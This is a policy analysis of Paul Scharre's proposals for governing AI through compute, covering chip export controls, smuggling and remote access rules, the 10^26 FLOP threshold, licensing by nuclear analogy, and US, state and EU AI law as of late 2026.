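The controls also fell far short of the perfect ones assumed in Scharre's calculation. He had warned in 2024 that they would need further measures against smuggling and against Chinese developers renting chips in foreign data centers. In January 2025 the Biden administration's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion set export and security terms for the global AI market, as described in the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025), and capped the computing power most countries could import.

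The rule also covered trained models. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* explains that weights trained on US-controlled hardware became subject to export controls unless the developer published them. This exception gave countries under the caps a reason to favor open-weight models, which are the hardest to control once released.

Scharre discussed the new rule in the CNAS podcast *Biden’s Big Bet to Control AI Diffusion with Paul Scharre* (2025). His 2024 report supports the logic of closing gaps in third countries and pairing chip controls with controls on some trained models. That does not amount to endorsing caps on most of the world, and he had earlier written a Foreign Policy essay titled *Decoupling Wastes U.S. Leverage on China*.

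The rule never took effect in full. On May 12, 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and then made large chip deals with Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, according to Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf*. Later that month, Scharre discussed the withdrawal and the Gulf deals in CNAS's *AI Diffusion with Paul Scharre* (2025).

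US policy on chip exports to China changed several times. In April 2025 the administration halted sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the controls. It allowed H20 sales again in July in return for 15 percent of the revenue, and in December it approved sales of the much stronger H200 for a 25 percent share, as the Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership* recounts. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the resulting rule could permit exports of up to one million chips.

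Scharre's projection depends on a fixed threshold, which these sales undo. The H200 reached customers in 2024, so if Chinese developers could buy all the H200s they wanted, the freeze would start that year instead of in 2020, and the wait to match a 2026 frontier model would fall from 24 months to eight.

In September 2025, after the United States had reopened H20 sales, China banned its firms from buying Nvidia products, according to ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025). ITIF, a Washington think tank that opposes broad controls, argues that cutting off American chips gives Chinese suppliers a protected market and speeds up their progress. Chinese commentators disagreed about the H200. Some feared that AI developers would fall behind without it. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, others warned against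 depending on a supply that Washington could suddenly cut off.

Scharre also expected China to develop its own chips eventually. By 2023 Huawei was selling a phone with an advanced Chinese-made processor, but Scharre doubted China could make such chips cheaply and in large numbers. He therefore thought controls could hinder access to large-scale compute for at least several years, but not forever. Charles Wessner reached a similar conclusion in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (2026) and argued for pairing targeted controls with investment in American innovation.

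### Smuggling and rented compute

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company now at the center of a US investigation, shows how a firm could get around the controls. According to Chris McGuire's *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), Megaspeed had $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023 and no experience running data centers. It then won a commitment from China's Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and spent them on AI chips. Sellers needed no license because the buyer was Singaporean on paper. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other companies kept supplying it.

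Nvidia's Jensen Huang told a Senate committee in December 2026 that he had not known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. He did not say how many it had received. Without that number, nobody can tell how much of China's progress came from diverted hardware and how much from efficient use of legal chips.

Renting was easier still, since a Chinese developer could use restricted chips in another country without importing any. A remote access rule addressing this took effect on November 19, 2026, four years after the first chip controls. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a data center now needs a license to use advanced chips if it provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China. Exporters also need licenses to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,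 Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned users.

McGuire calls the rule a positive step but points out that American law still does not prohibit selling AI chips to Chinese firms inside the United States. One such firm had been a main supplier to Megaspeed. He expects Congress to strengthen the controls by the end of the year, partly by writing into law a ban of at least 18 months on selling Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China.

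Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) estimates that strict limits on smuggling and renting chips, together with an end to H200 licenses, would raise the American lead in total computing power from sixfold to twelvefold in 2027. It puts the 2030 lead under these measures at anywhere from fivefold to seventeenfold, depending mainly on how many chips China makes itself, and at three- to fivefold under a looser policy that let Chinese firms rent from large American cloud companies.

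At Scharre's rate of algorithmic progress, each doubling of that lead adds only 8.4 months, so a sixfold lead corresponds to about 22 months and a twelvefold lead to about 30. This conversion is crude because no company puts a country's entire stock of chips into one training run. Chips also determine how many people can use a model and how many AI agents a company can run at once, so controls can limit what China does with a model even after failing to prevent its training.

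Whether an eight-month delay justifies chip controls depends on what happens in those months. Rhodium Group describes a dispute over recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls believe that the United States is months away from a decisive stage of this process and can slow down safely only if China does too. Huang and other opponents see the process as an ordinary step in AI development and prefer to keep China dependent on American hardware. If the first group is right, even a short delay could be very valuable. Scharre's projections do not resolve the dispute because they leave out AI's effect on AI research.

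### China's draft controls

On October 16, 2026, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). The draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not accessing them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology that is already public is exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

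In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, Scharre's CNAS colleague Vivek Chilukuri wrote that the draft could mark a shift away from China's long support for open-weight models. Even with a simplified license, Beijing could refuse approval for a particularly capable model. The fast diffusion Scharre describes depends on a developer who can afford to train a model and is free to publish it. The leading open models now come from China, so a refusal could delay access for developers elsewhere by months or years, although they would keep the models they had already downloaded.

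## What Scharre would regulate: compute thresholds, licensing and trained models

Scharre wants governments to write rules before AI has done serious harm, partly because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Another reason is that developers can't reliably tell what a new model will be able to do until they have trained it. He also thinks lawmakers respond too slowly once a danger appears. In the 2024 report, he argues that regulation will almost certainly come too late if governments wait for concrete harms.

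### The case for acting early

In a May 2023 NPR interview, *Can politicians catch up with AI?*, Scharre described "a huge disconnect" between the pace of AI and the pace of lawmaking. He and his CNAS colleague Vivek Chilukuri made the same point in a March 2024 TIME essay, *What an American Approach to AI Regulation Should Look Like*, noting that ChatGPT had gained 100 million users in two months, while Congress had last passed major technology regulation in 1996. Lawmaking has remained slow. Eleven AI bills got through committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

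Early rules may aim at the wrong thing, and Congress, which is slow to pass laws, is also slow to correct them. Scharre and Chilukuri accept this. They warn that fixed technical standards could be out of date almost at once and suggest that broad principles might last longer. They also suggest that an independent agency could adjust the rules over time, as existing agencies do for medicines and aircraft. Reasoning models show why rules may need such adjustment, since a law written in early 2024 around the size of pretraining runs would soon have been out of date.

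Early rules may also protect large companies from competition. Some leading AI companies were calling for regulation in 2024, and critics suspected them of wanting to shut out smaller rivals. Scharre and Chilukuri find the suspicion understandable, but reply that leaving social media unregulated did not produce healthy competition either. They want clear rules without huge compliance costs, which they admit is "no easy feat", and public computing resources for academics and start-ups. Whether a particular rule would reduce competition depends on how many companies it covers and what it requires of them.

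No one can recall a released model, which is a better reason to act early than the slowness of Congress, since a late law can still do some good. This argument supports a check before release. When Scharre wrote his report, the United States required companies to tell the government about a model, but that duty would not by itself stop a company from publishing it.

### The 10^26 threshold

President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023, required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the models' potential hazards and the companies' safety tests. Scharre explains that the administration chose this threshold because no publicly known model had been trained with that much compute, so no one knew what such a model could do. He therefore treats the threshold as a trigger for scrutiny. Companies would report on their models, officials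 would learn how dangerous the models were, and regulators could later use that evidence.

The difficulty is that a training run of 10^26 FLOP produces a more capable model every year. Scharre projects that a run of that size would cost $155 million in 2024 and, as chips improve, $30 million in 2029. He projects that the cost of matching the 2024 model's performance would fall much faster, to around $10 million in 2026 and less than $1 million in 2028, because better algorithms also reduce the compute required. At his rates, matching it in 2028 would take about 2 × 10^24 FLOP (he rounds it to 10^24), far below the reporting threshold.

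Scharre describes three ways to respond. If models at the 2024 threshold turn out to be dangerous, for example by helping people develop biological weapons, regulators may need to lower the threshold as algorithms improve. If regulators want to cover only the most advanced models at any time, they may need to raise it. Or they could keep it at 10^26 to slow the spread of abilities that don't exist yet. The table applies his growth rates to each option, with the cost of a training run at the threshold in parentheses.

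| Year | Lowered to match 2024 performance | Fixed | Raised with frontier compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10^26 ($155 million) | 10^26 ($155 million) | 10^26 ($155 million) |
| 2026 | 1.4 × 10^25 ($11 million) | 10^26 ($80 million) | 1.1 × 10^27 ($860 million) |
| 2028 | 1.9 × 10^24 ($800,000) | 10^26 ($41 million) | 1.2 × 10^28 ($4.8 billion) |

Lowering the threshold would soon extend regulation to universities and small companies, which is hard to justify unless the models are dangerous. Scharre says the models may not be dangerous, or society may learn to protect itself against them, and in either case their spread is not necessarily a problem.

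A fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP would delay the spread of frontier capabilities. Scharre expects frontier models to reach 10^28 FLOP in the late 2020s. Algorithms would then need almost five years to improve a hundredfold, so a developer who stayed below the threshold could not match those models until the early 2030s. Few developers would be affected in the meantime, since a training run at the threshold would still cost tens of millions of dollars.

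The pause in the growth of training runs has made two of these options less effective. A threshold that rose automatically would now stand at about 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP, more than twice the largest known training run, so it would cover no publicly known model. Even the fixed threshold misses most of Anthropic's frontier models, if the company is right that most of them used no more than 10^26 FLOP. A regulator who wanted to keep covering frontier models would now have to consider lowering the threshold, which Scharre expected only if older capabilities proved dangerous.

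### Compute as a measure of risk

Scharre concedes that compute is only an input and that the potential harm comes from a model's capabilities. But a developer can plan and calculate how much compute it will use before training starts, when nobody can yet reliably predict the model's capabilities.

Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for such thresholds to work well. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended a more limited use of compute, as a first filter to find models that deserve a closer look, with precautions decided by other means. Scharre's view is close to theirs. Hooker's objection applies most strongly to a law that uses compute to measure danger, but a filter also fails if dangerous models regularly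 fall below the threshold. The 2023 order partly addressed this by setting a threshold a thousand times lower, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that statutes should apply to large AI developers instead of to particular models or uses. A Michigan bill takes a similar approach. According to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, the bill has no compute threshold and applies to developers that spent at least $100 million over the past year, including at least $5 million on one model.

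Such a rule would cover a large company's most efficient models, and regulators would not have to decide which computing operations count as training. It fits the industry of 2026 better than a per-model threshold. But it does nothing about a small developer who cheaply reproduces an older model's dangerous ability. On Scharre's figures, a developer in 2028 could match a 2024 model at the threshold for less than $1 million, well below Michigan's spending limits, and with far less than 10^26 FLOP. Covering large developers would help regulators find new dangers early, but they would need a much broader rule to contain old ones.

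### Licensing and the nuclear precedent

Scharre mildly favored licensing in the NPR interview, saying that licensing the training of very powerful models would "probably make some sense". The 2024 report is weak evidence of his support, because in it he only notes that some researchers, including some at leading AI companies, have proposed government licensing above a compute threshold. His March 2024 essay with Chilukuri does not call for licensing.

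Scharre went further in his September 2024 op-ed, *Regulating AI Is Easier Than You Think*. He describes a system in which only authorized computing providers could acquire large numbers of advanced chips, and "only licensed, trusted AI companies" could get enough computing power to train the most capable models. This would license a company's access to compute rather than require approval for each model before release. Officials could examine the company's security and testing practices in advance, but they would not yet know what its next model could do. Scharre does not say what would make a company trusted or who would decide.

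Scharre argues that such a system is feasible because a few countries control the supply of advanced chips. In 2024, he wrote, only Taiwan made the most advanced ones, using critical technology from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. The Dutch company ASML was the only producer of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed to make them. These countries could therefore agree to sell advanced chips only to countries that regulate computing hardware. The buyers would track the chips, know who was using them, and make sure that AI training and deployment were safe.

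Scharre cites nuclear non-proliferation as the precedent. Governments used the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency to restrict weapons-grade uranium and plutonium while letting civilian nuclear power spread. Thirty-two countries now operate nuclear power plants, and nine have nuclear weapons. Scharre also wants AI controls to come with shared benefits. He suggests giving trusted researchers access to powerful models through a national cloud, and creating an international computing center for AI safety research modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory.

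Rebecca Gibbons argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Scharre's comparison does work for supply, because advanced chips, like fissile material, are physical, hard to make and available from few sources. It works less well in other respects. Every new bomb needs its own uranium or plutonium, whereas a developer needs the chips only once to train a model and can then copy it at almost no cost. The amount of material needed for a bomb is also fairly stable, and international inspectors treat about 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough, whereas the compute needed to reach a given level of AI performance halves every 8.4 months. Finally, inspectors can distinguish ordinary reactor fuel from weapons-grade uranium by measuring it, but the same chips can train a harmless model or a dangerous one.

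Scharre's own report is more cautious than the op-ed, since he expects limits on compute only to slow the spread of capabilities. Chips may be easier to regulate than software, as the op-ed argues, but once a dangerous model has been trained, copying it doesn't require more chips.

### Export controls on trained models

Scharre would pair chip controls with controls on some trained models, because Chinese developers could otherwise get around the chip controls by downloading American open-weight models. He mentions export controls on trained models above a compute threshold as one possibility.

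Publication makes this difficult, because a file that anyone can download in the United States can also be downloaded in China. To keep an open-weight model from China, the government would have to stop its developer from publishing it to anyone, including Americans. That goes much further than controlling the sale of a chip, and the Biden administration avoided it by exempting published weights from its AI Diffusion Rule. Joe Khawam argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints. The leading open-weight models now come from China, where an American ban on publishing would have no effect.

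The United States used export controls on trained models in June 2026, though in a different situation. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary, and about a day later the Commerce Department required a license to provide either model to any "foreign person", including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not sort users by nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. The department lifted the restriction less than three weeks later. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the reversal as part of a volatile approach to AI controls.

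The legal basis for the restriction was uncertain. The models were on Anthropic's servers, and people abroad received only answers to their prompts. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says it is unsettled whether a provider "exports" anything in that case. An Anthropic customer sued, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its authority. The restriction was also hard to sustain while people could get comparable capabilities elsewhere, as Michael Aaron Cody points out in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026).

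This was a poor test of Scharre's proposal, which is mainly about keeping weights from spreading. Anthropic had not published the weights, so it could withdraw the models, add safeguards and restore them, which is impossible with a downloaded model. A flaw in the safeguards also has little to do with a user's nationality. But Cody's objection applies to Scharre's proposal too, because controls on American weights only delay access until someone else publishes an equivalent model. Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude that the United States cannot stop frontier AI from spreading through export controls and should regulate it at home instead.

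Rasser, by contrast, thinks the government acted crudely because it had no trusted process for checking a security claim and choosing a proportionate response. He proposes a review agency created by statute, with emergency powers and protections against industry capture. His proposal resembles the independent agency that Scharre and Chilukuri had suggested two years earlier. The June episode is good evidence for writing the procedure before an emergency.

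### The law in late 2026

President Trump rescinded Biden's 2023 order in January 2025. Scharre and Chilukuri had called the order "a valuable first step" but warned that only Congress could create a lasting legal framework. The 10^26 figure remains in state law.

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's first attempt to use the threshold, objecting partly that the bill focused on the largest models and could overlook smaller, specialized ones that were just as dangerous. On September 29, 2025, he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold but requires less (Gluck 2025, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and must report serious safety incidents. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes SB 53 as the first enforceable US framework for the most advanced AI systems,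 and says it starts with transparency to build evidence for later regulation. Scharre saw the same purpose in the 2023 order. SB 53 counts compute used in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and from 2027 a state agency must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions.

New York's legislature passed its own law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes that made it more similar to California's. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that these laws, along with measures in Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts, share core priorities with international approaches.

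The European Union set a threshold ten times lower. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, about half of GPT-4's total. A developer can contest that presumption, and the European Commission can change the threshold. At the rate of algorithmic progress Scharre uses, a model trained with 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026 would match one trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024, so the EU's threshold is close to where the American one would now be if it had been lowered gradually.

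In their March 2024 essay, Scharre and Chilukuri described the EU law as focused on social harms such as discrimination in hiring, and said it would not favor innovation. Their description omits the law's rules for the most capable models, which include a duty to report serious incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* says that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public software repository, and suggests that uncertainty about the law's scope may be part of the reason.

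In June 2026, Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary 30-day review of new models before release. Classified capability tests determine which models are covered, according to Legis1. This avoids using compute as an imperfect proxy for capability, but developers can't use a secret test of a finished model to check, before training, whether it will be covered. The order also rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

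In practice the government has come close to such a requirement. After the action against Anthropic, OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), which calls this de facto licensing. By October the administration had still not published its framework, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, said it was unclear which models the framework covered.

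This informal version has the main danger of licensing without the protection of a statute. The James Madison Institute warns that if the White House vets models before release, it can extract concessions from companies whose revenue depends on approval. Its example is China, where regulators turned a light registration requirement into a licensing system by withholding approval. The worry is plausible in the United States. In March 2026, three months before the export order, Anthropic tried to restrict some uses of its models, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Scharre's "trusted" companies would be open to the same pressure unless a law defined how a company earns that status and how it can appeal.

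*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal bills that would put formal rules in place. All would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, which is licensing at a later stage than Scharre proposed in September 2024. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and have models tested even before internal use.

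The SAFE AI Act would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs to AI development. The government could use that power to limit compute, which would bring federal law closer to Scharre's idea of controlling AI through its physical inputs. The Commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months. At the growth rates in Scharre's report, the effective compute of frontier models would increase about 26-fold in that time.
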